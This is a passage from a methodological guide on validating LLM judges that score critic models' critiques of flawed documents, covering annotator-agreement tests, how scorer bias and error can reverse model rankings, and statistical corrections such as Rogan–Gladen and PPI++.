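Experts also disagree with one another, so a scorer shouldn't be expected to match every ruling. In FLAWS, two annotators agreed on 88.8% of the cases (253/285), while the scorer agreed with a single annotator 91.9% of the time. The scorer therefore agreed with a typical annotator at least as often as another annotator did. This comparison includes the contested cases, so it is better evidence for the scorer than the 97.2% figure.

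*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for 54 language models that graded answers against a reference. Three people graded the same 1,994 answers, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801. A model counted as human-like if its kappa with the people was within one standard deviation of that average.

Han and colleagues also show why correlation is not enough. In their example, a judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. In their tests, 36 of the 54 models had a correlation of at least 0.80, but nine of those failed the comparison based on kappa. The other 27 formed the top tier, and four of them agreed with people unusually well.

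The cut-off is unreliable because its standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three people. The models also had a reference answer for every item, so their results are more relevant to scoring hits than to judging objections.

#### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

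Suppose three experts rule on 100 critiques. The researcher leaves one expert out and calculates the share of critiques on which the scorer matches the other two at least as well as that expert does. The researcher then calculates the share on which the expert matches them at least as well as the scorer does, so ties count for both. The scorer beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance. The researcher repeats this for the other two experts, corrects for running several tests, and passes the scorer if it beats at least half of the three experts.

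The allowance reflects how much cheaper the scorer is than the human annotators it would replace. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A scorer can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than an expert, so passing means only that replacing the expert is a reasonable trade-off between cost and quality.

A useless scorer can pass the test when false alarms are rare. Suppose the three experts agree on all 100 controls and find five false alarms. A scorer that never records a false alarm ties with whichever expert is left out on 95 of the controls and loses on the other five. The scorer therefore ties or wins on 95% of controls, and the expert does so on 100%. This five-point gap is well within the allowance of 20 points, so the scorer beats all three experts under the test.

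Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving more weight to cases with rare labels. The five false alarms would then count as much as the other 95 controls combined. The scorer's share would drop to 50%, and the scorer would fail the test. The test needs this correction when it is used on controls.

Their method also has a version for researchers who can find only one expert. It tests whether the scorer matches that expert better than non-experts do. In the knee-pain trial, a researcher could compare how well the scorer and three graduate students match one trial methodologist's rulings.

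#### When no three experts can judge everything

The original test requires the same annotators to rule on every case, which is difficult when the documents come from many subfields. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each case still needs at least three human rulings, but the annotators can differ from case to case. A program repeatedly draws a random set of cases with three human rulings each and calculates alpha. It then replaces one ruling per case with the model's and calculates alpha again.

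The model passes if, with 95% confidence, alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement (one minus alpha). If the experts' alpha were 0.73, as in FLAWS, the allowed drop would be 0.027. In the example of the five false alarms, a scorer that never recorded a false alarm would fail this test, because replacing one of the three unanimous experts with it would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

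Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, none of which involved scoring critiques. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or in 95 if each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every model failed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90, so clear agreement among humans does not guarantee that a model will agree with them.

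Researchers should run the test separately on hits and on false alarms, since a scorer could easily pass on one and fail on the other. About 100 cases were often enough for the test, although yes-or-no rulings needed more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations even random answers began to pass once alpha dropped below 0.1.

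### What to report

The four counts matter more than any single figure, because a reader can calculate every statistic in this section from them. The report should also name the scorer's exact version and prompt, and say how many documents the cases came from. Ideally, it should give results for each critic model too, because a scorer with high overall agreement may still not rank the models correctly. The 63 agreed hits in FLAWS average only about 13 per critic model, which is too few to show much about any one of them.

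The table below uses the FLAWS results for hits and the 100 invented controls for false alarms. The Wilson intervals assume that the cases are independent.

| What to report | Hits (FLAWS) | False alarms (invented controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes / scorer only / experts only / neither | 62 / 6 / 1 / 184 | 2 / 3 / 3 / 92 |
| Contested cases left out | 32 | Unknown, with one expert |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 98% (92% to 100%) | 40% (12% to 77%) |
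| Specificity (95% interval) | 97% (93% to 99%) | 97% (91% to 99%) |
| Precision | 91% | 40% |
| Agreement between experts | 89%, alpha 0.73 | Unknown, with one expert |
| Scorer's agreement with a single expert, all cases | 92% | 94% |

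## How scorer errors change which model looks more candid

Whether a scorer ranks two critic models correctly depends on how it errs on each one, and a short formula shows how much those errors distort the comparison.

### Equal errors shrink the difference

A recorded hit rate adds the misses that the scorer credits by mistake to the real hits that it credits, much like the equation that Jain and colleagues fitted to their feedback judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this formula for models that mark answers right or wrong, and it works equally well for hits:

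recorded hit rate = sensitivity × true hit rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true hit rate)

Suppose one critic model names 60% of the seeded flaws and another names 50%, and the scorer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both. The first model's recorded hit rate is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40, or 58%, and the second's is still 50%. The first model still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

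When the scorer has the same error rates for every model, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index. In this example, the index is 0.8. If the index is zero, the scorer records the same hit rate for every model, and if it is negative, the scorer reverses their order. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance, so a researcher would need nearly 60% more documents to detect it here than with a perfect scorer.

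The same formula applies to false alarms, where scorer errors can shrink the difference between models much more. The hypothetical scorer for the 100 controls in the previous section had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 97%, so its factor is only 0.37. If two models raise false alarms on 5% and 10% of controls, it records 4.9% and 6.7%. The second model invents flaws twice as often as the first, but a researcher would need nearly six times as many controls to detect the difference with this scorer as with an error-free one.

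Older evidence from trivia questions shows that a ranking can hold up well when scoring errors affect every model alike. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 questions and compared 13 automatic judges with human markers. One judge accepted any answer that contained a reference answer word for word. Its agreement with the humans, measured by Scott's pi (a close relative of kappa), was 0.64, while Llama-3 70B's was 0.88. Yet its ranking of the nine models was closer to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for Llama-3 70B.

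The string match scored every model 10 to 22 percentage points too low. Llama-3 70B's scores were within four points of the human scores for eight of the models, but 7.5 points too high for the ninth, Llama-2 13B Chat.

However, the string match's lead is small. The published correlations are averages over random sets of six models. On the full scores for all nine models, the string match puts one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Llama-3 70B gets that pair wrong and one other, whose human scores differ by only half a point. I wouldn't conclude that string matching ranks models better, but a scorer that is badly wrong about every score can evidently still get the order almost right.

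### Unequal errors can reverse the ranking

Suppose the scorer makes different errors on two critic models. Model A writes hedged prose, and the scorer fails to count some of its hits. Model B writes long, blunt lists, and the scorer counts nearly all its hits but also counts some of its misses as hits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 60% | 55% |
| Scorer sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
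| Scorer specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Real hits credited, as a share of all flaws | 48.0% | 52.3% |
| Misses credited, as a share of all flaws | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Recorded hit rate | 49% | 57% |

Model A finds more flaws, but Model B appears to lead by eight points. A pooled validation would barely reveal this error. With equal numbers of critiques from each model, the scorer's overall sensitivity would be 87%, its specificity 94% and its agreement with the experts 90%.

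The scorer understates Model A's score by about 11 points and overstates Model B's by about two. This 13-point error is larger than A's real lead of five points, so B looks more candid. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the general rule that the error in a comparison equals the difference between the two groups' net scoring errors. Epidemiologists have known this since the 1950s from diagnostic tests that work better in one group of patients than in another.

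Crayton compared prompts rather than models. Six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer's pooled F1 score over 288 responses was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses (33%) under one prompt and 1 of 38 (3%) under another. With so few cases, a test across all six prompts could not rule out that these differences were due to chance.

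A second check used 300 matched cases, each with the same model and question under different prompts. One kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer but only 2.3 according to the reference rater, a difference of 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference rater was also a language model, so this is evidence that scoring can distort a comparison, but it doesn't show which rater was right.

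#### A reversal in real data

Fiedler found that two models' ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, reversed when a judge scored their reasoning instead of their answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge decided that the reasoning led to the correct option on 69.9% of the questions for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen.

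The judge's sensitivity was 75% for Gemma's answers and 99% for Qwen's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 35% and 40%. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the models in the wrong order. Some of Gemma 3's answers may have reached the right option through weak reasoning. Rejecting those answers would be reasonable, but the set-up counts the rejections as judge errors.

The distortion also varied by subject. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by about the same amount, so the 2.5-point gap it recorded was almost exactly right. In engineering, it recorded a 9.3-point lead for Gemma when the true lead was 1.2 points. Validating a scorer on biology papers therefore doesn't show that it will score the same critic models without favoring one of them on engineering papers.

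### Why a scorer treats critic models differently

#### Length

If each irrelevant comment has a 2% chance of a false match, as assumed earlier, a critique that misses the flaw has a 6% chance of false credit with three comments and a 26% chance with 15. The scorer's specificity is then 94% for the brief model and 74% for the wordy one. If both models actually find half the flaws and the scorer credits every real hit, their recorded hit rates are 53% and 63%.

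These results depend heavily on the chance that the scorer falsely matches a comment to an error the model missed. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper, and the scorer credited it with finding 71 of the errors. If each comment had a 0.2% chance of falsely matching a missed error, about three of the 71 hits would be false. At 2%, more than 50 would be false. This calculation is rough because it treats comments as independent and all the papers as equally long. A spot check of a few matches can't distinguish 0.2% from 2%.

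Penalizing critiques for length would be unfair, because the CriticGPT study found that longer critiques also catch more real flaws. Still, judges may reward length for its own sake. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which language models gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. Those scores were for overall quality, and a yes-or-no question about one specified flaw is probably less prone to this effect.

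#### Softened wording

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model more polite and tentative. "Staff know the group in advance" might become "the authors may wish to consider whether staff could anticipate the group". Suppose the hit rule accepts both versions, but the change lowers the scorer's sensitivity from 95% to 80%. If the true hit rate stays at 60% and specificity at 98%, the recorded hit rate falls from 58% to 49%. A researcher comparing the model before and after post-training could wrongly conclude that it had become less candid.

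The closest evidence comes from Thakur and colleagues, who tested several models before and after post-training, which tends to make models wrap their answers in extra words. Human markers scored the original Mistral 7B model 11 points above its chat version. The lead was 39 points when answers had to match a reference exactly, 13 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 11 when Llama-3 70B was. So the change in style badly distorted the exact-match scores but had little effect on those from two good language models.

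That result is about wordiness. Hedging may be harder to score, as Pradhan and Goley's trouble with soft doubts suggests. A direct test on critiques from the same model before and after post-training would be more informative than either result.

#### A scorer from the same family

A scorer may also favour critiques written by itself or by a closely related model. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight showed this preference. Revealing the names slightly weakened the preference, so hiding them is not enough to prevent it.

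Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on whether an output met a specific criterion. This task is closer than ranking eight answers to deciding whether a critique names a flaw. For programming tasks, software tests determined the correct verdicts. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, while for two Claude judges the ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8. GPT-5's errors were rare, however, as 97% of its verdicts were correct. On simple criteria such as "no commas", most of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the preference was statistically clear for only two.

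Shared mistakes could explain part of the result on programming tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. An answer key offers some protection against this error when scoring hits, but not when scoring objections to controls. A scorer that shares the critic model's misconception may accept an invented flaw in a control as real. Using a scorer from the same model family as the critic may therefore distort false-alarm rates more than hit rates.

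Other studies found weaker or opposite effects:

- After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B was harder on its own.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to critique scoring because its judges compared written feedback. The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge was 2.8% harder on its own.
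- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the judges' scores and found no family preference.

Fiedler's second judge is another counterexample, since it came from the Gemma family and underrated a Gemma model.

A researcher can't predict the size or even the direction of the effect from the scorer's model family. It is safer to use a scorer whose family has no critic model in the comparison. Rust's clinical trial study lacked this protection, since it used two Claude judges and a Claude model won. A panel of scorers from several families also helps, but in Pombal and colleagues' tests it only reduced the preference.

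### Rewriting the same critique

A researcher can test for these effects by changing the wording of a critique while keeping its content. For the knee-pain trial, a short, blunt critique might read "Staff can work out a patient's group from the birth date." The softened version is "It may be worth asking whether staff could work out a patient's group from the birth date." A long version of each adds a dozen true remarks about other parts of the report.

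Suppose the researcher does this for 60 critiques that contain the hit and 60 that do not, and the scorer gives these verdicts:

| Version | Credited, of 60 with the hit | Credited, of 60 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short and blunt | 57 | 1 |
| Short and softened | 48 | 1 |
| Long and blunt | 56 | 9 |
| Long and softened | 47 | 8 |

Softening lowers the scorer's sensitivity from 95% to 80%, and length lowers its specificity from 98% to 85%. Because every critique appears in every version, the researcher can also count how many verdicts changed between versions. Suppose that, among the short critiques with the hit, the scorer credited only the blunt version in ten cases and only the softened version in one. If tone made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

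Experts need to read the rewritten critiques, because a careless rewrite can add or remove the hit. The researcher should also run the scorer twice on the unchanged critiques, since some models give different verdicts on identical text. Fiedler saw this with Mistral Large. If a language model does the rewriting, it should come from a model family that isn't being compared, or its style may affect the results.

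The same method can test for family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to text that is highly predictable to the judge. If predictability also causes family preference, another model's critiques should get a higher recorded hit rate after a model from the scorer's family rewrites them.

The rewriting test shows which kinds of wording mislead a scorer, but real critic models mix these kinds of wording and find different flaws, so the test can't replace expert rulings on each model's own critiques. Experts need to rule on many cases. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292 negative cases per group. The rewriting test usually needs fewer because it compares versions of the same critique.

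### Checking whether a ranking depends on the scorer

Another approach is to recalculate the ranking without the scorer's verdicts and see whether it changes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in two ways in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They asked three models for the bibliographic details of 931 papers and checked about 23,000 fields, such as the title, year and page numbers. Gemini 3 Flash got 88.9% of the fields right, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.4%.

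Fixed rules classified about 94% of the fields, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the other 1,472. Gemini came from the same company as the winning model, so a reader might suspect favouritism.

In one check, a person relabelled 521 fields that the judge had classified, some of them from other parts of the study. The person agreed with the judge on 80.4% of them, and using the human labels instead changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. That small change offers little reassurance about the judge, because the judge's choices had no effect on the accuracy figures. The judge and the person could choose only between "partially correct", "substituted" and "fabricated", none of which counted as correct, and only the fixed rules could mark a field correct.

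In the other check, Rao and Callison-Burch ranked the models using only the fields that the rules had settled, and the order stayed the same. Their published rates imply scores on those fields of about 94% for Gemini, 88% for GPT-5 and 85% for Claude. This subset leaves out every wrong value but keeps the missing ones, so it favours a model that guesses over one that leaves a field blank. GPT-5's lead over Claude grows from one point to about three.

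The automated judge and the person did differ on the kinds of error they found. In the human check, the judge labeled 158 fields as fabricated, while the person labeled only 112. Rao and Callison-Burch report that GPT-5 had the highest fabrication rate of the three models, but neither check shows whether that ranking would hold if a person labeled the fields.

Both checks suit critique scoring if researchers apply them to the model ranking. They can replace the scorer's verdicts with expert rulings on a random sample from each critic model and rank the models again. They can also rank the models on flaws that need little interpretation, such as a changed number that a critique must quote. If the order holds on these easy flaws but not on the full set, the cause could be scorer error or real differences in the models' abilities, and expert rulings on the harder flaws can show which.

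### Combining hits and false alarms

Researchers sometimes combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It comes from signal-detection theory, which studies how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Here, it measures how well a critic model tells flawed documents from sound ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

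d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the two rates are equal, and a higher value means better discrimination. Signal-detection researchers also call d′ "sensitivity", but it is a property of the critic model and is different from scorer sensitivity.

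Suppose Model A raises false alarms on 10% of controls and Model B on 20%. The scorer's errors on hits are the same as before. On false alarms, the scorer has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 97% for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate | 60% | 55% |
| True false-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| True d′ | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| Recorded hit rate | 48.8% | 56.8% |
| Recorded false-alarm rate | 6.7% | 10.4% |
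| Recorded d′ | 1.47 | 1.43 |

Model A is better on both measures and has a much higher true d′. The recorded results show the two models nearly tied because the scorer rejected many of A's hits and failed to flag most of B's false alarms. Model A's recorded d′ of 1.47 is close to its true value of 1.53, but its recorded hit rate and false-alarm rate are both too low.

Rare false alarms make d′ unstable. If a model has no recorded false alarms, the z-score of its false-alarm rate is infinite. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a common correction that adds half a case to the count and one to the total. For a model with a 60% hit rate and no false alarms, this gives a d′ of about 2.8 with 100 controls but 2.2 with 20. Comparisons of d′ should therefore use the same controls for every model.

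The d′ formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally in flawed and sound documents. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative for cases where it doesn't. Seeded-flaw tests add a further complication because a hit requires naming one particular flaw, while any invented flaw counts as a false alarm. d′ is best reported alongside the hit and false-alarm rates.

#### What silence means

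Even a perfect scorer can't tell whether a silent model failed to see the flaw or saw it and did not say so. Signal-detection theory offers a clue in the criterion, which describes how much evidence an observer wants before speaking:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means a model is more reluctant to object. Suppose Model C names 30% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 2% of controls. Its d′ is 1.53, the same as Model A's, but its c is 1.29, compared with 0.51 for Model A. Model C may distinguish flawed from sound documents as well as Model A does, but require stronger evidence before it objects. But a model that notices only the easiest 30% of flaws and reports all of them could produce the same figures.

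Changing the model's reasons to report a flaw can help separate these explanations. *Represented but misread*, which studies whether language models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. In theory, this should change the criterion and leave d′ unchanged. A researcher could similarly tell a critic model that most of the reports contain a serious flaw. If it then names many real flaws it had left out before and few false ones, it could probably already detect them. If only its false alarms increase, it probably couldn't detect the flaws it had left out.

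## Correcting model comparisons for scorer error

Once experts have measured how a scorer errs on each critic model, a researcher can work back from the recorded hit rates to the true ones. The oldest method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen estimated how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge answers, and it works the same way for hits:

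corrected rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

### Applying the correction

In the earlier example, Model A finds more flaws than Model B, but the scorer ranks B higher. The scorer credits 80% of Model A's hits and 2% of its misses, so it would record 2% if Model A named no flaws and 80% if Model A named them all. The recorded 48.8% lies 60% of the way from 2% to 80%, so the corrected rate is 60%. For Model B, the range is 10% to 95%, and the recorded 56.75% lies 55% of the way between them, so the corrected rate is 55%.

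| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hit rate | 48.8% | 56.75% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 98% | 95% and 90% |
| Corrected with the model's own errors | 0.468 ÷ 0.78 = 60% | 0.4675 ÷ 0.85 = 55% |
| Corrected with pooled errors (87.5% and 94%) | 0.428 ÷ 0.815 = 53% | 0.5075 ÷ 0.815 = 62% |

Correcting with pooled error rates leaves the models in the wrong order, because subtracting the same number from both models' rates and dividing by the same positive number cannot change which rate is larger. Here the correction widens B's false lead from 8.0 points to 9.8.

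Pooling lets a researcher audit one model and reuse the result for the others. Fiedler suggests first checking whether Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) differs between the models, and treats a difference near zero as necessary but not sufficient for pooling. In the example, the index is 0.78 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B, and with 100 audited hits and 100 audited non-hits per model, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The scorer's error rates still differ between the models, but the differences partly cancel in the index because the scorer is too strict with A and too generous with B. Comparing sensitivity alone would have shown the problem, because the 15-point difference has an interval of about 6 to 24 points.

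### How certain the corrected gap is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. If *p* is the recorded rate, *θ* the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly:

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *θ*² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ *m*₀] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term comes from the *n* critiques that only the scorer has read (the test set), the second from the *m*₁ audited critiques that experts ruled hits, and the third from the *m*₀ audited critiques that they ruled not hits. The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

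Suppose each model has 500 scored critiques, 100 audited hits and 100 audited non-hits.

| Source of uncertainty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 scored critiques | ±5.6 points | ±5.1 points |
| 100 audited hits | ±6.0 points | ±2.8 points |
| 100 audited non-hits | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| All three combined | ±8.4 points | ±6.6 points |

The margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so Model A's lead is 5 points with a margin of 10.6, or anywhere from about 6 points behind to 16 ahead. The correction restores the right order, but because this interval includes zero, the result doesn't establish that Model A is better.

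The uncorrected comparison puts Model A 8.0 points behind with a margin of error of only 6.2, so a researcher who ignored scorer error would report a statistically significant lead for the wrong model.

Scoring an unlimited number of critiques would eliminate the first term, but uncertainty from the audited cases would still leave a margin of 7.5 points. These figures treat the two models' results as independent. If both models reviewed the same documents, a researcher can resample whole documents and keep each pair of critiques together, as Fiedler recommends. This usually narrows the interval because a flaw that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

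Lee and colleagues refine the interval for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each audited group and about two of each to the test set, then shifting the interval's centre slightly. For Model A, the refined interval is 52% to 69%, almost the same as the simple one. In their simulations, the refined interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

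Dividing a fixed total of 200 audited cases into 150 hits and 50 non-hits would cut Model A's margin of error from 8.4 to 7.7 points, because most of its audit uncertainty comes from its hits. But experts have to read a critique before they know which group it belongs to, so filling these quotas takes extra rulings.

#### Why a small denominator is dangerous

The correction divides every error in the recorded rate by Youden's index. A one-point error becomes 1.25 points when the index is 0.8 and five points when it is 0.2. When the index is close to zero, the corrected rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

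A weak false-alarm scorer is a more realistic worry than a useless hit scorer. The hypothetical false-alarm scorer from the earlier examples has an index of only 0.37. It records false alarms on 6.7% of Model A's controls, and the correction gives the true rate of 10%. However, the 95% interval for its sensitivity ran from 12% to 77%, and those two values give corrected rates of 41% and 5%. A specificity of 93% instead of 97% would reduce the corrected rate to zero.

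A correction can therefore make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues tested this on six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They split the data 100 times into a test set and a calibration set, whose human labels they used to measure the judge's errors. They counted how often each method reproduced the full ranking based on human votes.

| Judge | Share used for calibration | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
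|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the models well, so a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. The correction helped once the calibration set was larger.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids dividing by Youden's index altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels by measuring how far the predictions are off on average. For Model A, the steps are:

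1. Average the scorer's verdicts on the 500 critiques, which gives 48.8%.
2. Draw another 200 of the model's critiques at random and have both the experts and the scorer rule on them. Suppose the experts find 120 hits and the scorer records 98.
3. Subtract the scorer's count from the experts' and divide by 200, which gives 11 points.
4. Add this difference to the first average, which gives 59.8%.

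For Model B, suppose the experts find 110 hits in 200 critiques and the scorer records 114. The difference is −2 points, so the estimate is 56.75% minus 2 points, or about 54.8%. Model A again leads by 5 points, and the researcher did not have to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

The method is efficient when the scorer is good. The scorer and the experts agree on about 87% of Model A's critiques, so most of the differences are zero and their average is fairly stable. With a poor scorer, the differences vary more than the expert rulings do, and the researcher would do better to use the expert rulings alone.

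Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight, *λ*:

estimate = experts' average + *λ* × (scorer's average on the 500 − scorer's average on the 200)

A *λ* of 1 gives the original method, and a *λ* of 0 uses only the expert rulings. The best value depends on how well the scorer's verdicts track the experts' and on how many critiques have a scorer verdict but no expert ruling. It is about 0.54 for Model A and 0.61 for Model B.

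For yes-or-no verdicts, an even simpler calculation replaces each scorer verdict with the share of audited cases with that verdict in which experts found a hit. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive this estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It has the smallest possible variance in large samples, and they show that PPI++ with the best *λ* matches it. The earlier weighted audit of 1,000 critiques calculated its 30.5% hit rate this way.

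### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods on Models A and B, with 500 scored critiques and 200 audited ones per model.

| Method | Model A's estimated lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scorer verdicts | −8.0 points | ±6.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled errors | −9.8 points | ±7.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own errors | +5.0 points | ±10.6 |
| Experts alone | +5.0 points | ±9.7 |
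| Prediction-powered inference | +5.0 points | ±8.6 |
| PPI++ | +5.0 points | ±7.1 |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead, and their fairly small margins of error make that result look well supported. Among the rest, PPI++ does best, and Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than using only the 200 expert rulings. With unlimited scored critiques, Rogan–Gladen would do better than those rulings alone.

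That advantage depends on a good scorer. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels, even with unlimited scored cases. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

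Chen and colleagues prove that even the original prediction-powered method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the scorer is perfect. In their test on real data, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged three pairs of chatbots, and humans labeled only 10% of the roughly 400 to 500 comparisons per pair. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

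PPI++ is therefore the better default when experts can rule on a random sample of each model's critiques.

#### When the audit has a different share of positives

Rogan–Gladen is preferable when the share of hits or false alarms differs between the audited cases and the test set. For example, a researcher might add false objections to some critiques of controls because natural ones are rare. Suppose half of 200 audited critiques then contain a false alarm. The scorer with 40% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 43 of them, while the experts would flag 100. Prediction-powered inference would add this 28.5-point difference to Model A's false-alarm rate, raising it from 6.7% to 35.2%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10%, provided the scorer detected added objections at the same rate as natural ones.

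Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They held the true rate in the test set at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

Rogan–Gladen doesn't correct for sampling by the scorer's verdict, so the researcher has to weight such cases under either method, as in the earlier audit. Choosing each new case based on earlier expert rulings adds a further problem, because most prediction-powered evaluation methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes this assumption and develops a version for rankings that relaxes it.

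#### A test on real models

Fiedler compared the methods on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models whose biology ranking the judge had reversed. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared errors | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
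| Rogan–Gladen, own errors | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Using shared error rates for the models made both comparisons worse than no correction. In maths, the check on Youden's index had not detected the problem, because the interval for the difference between the models included zero.

In biology, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled cases, so an unrepresentative sample of them may explain the overstatement. The best response to such a poor scorer is to make a weaker claim or find a better scorer.

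### Showing that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether a model's false-alarm rate is below an acceptable limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan–Gladen formula into a test for this. They convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the recorded rate, then lower the recorded-rate limit to allow for sampling error in the test set and the audit.

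Suppose the limit is 25%, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for false alarms. A model exactly at the limit would have a recorded rate of 0.90 × 25% + 0.05 × 75%, or 26.25%. With 1,000 scored controls and an audit of 50 false alarms and 150 other cases, the cutoff drops, and a model passes only if its recorded rate is below about 22.6%, which corresponds to a corrected rate below about 20.7%.

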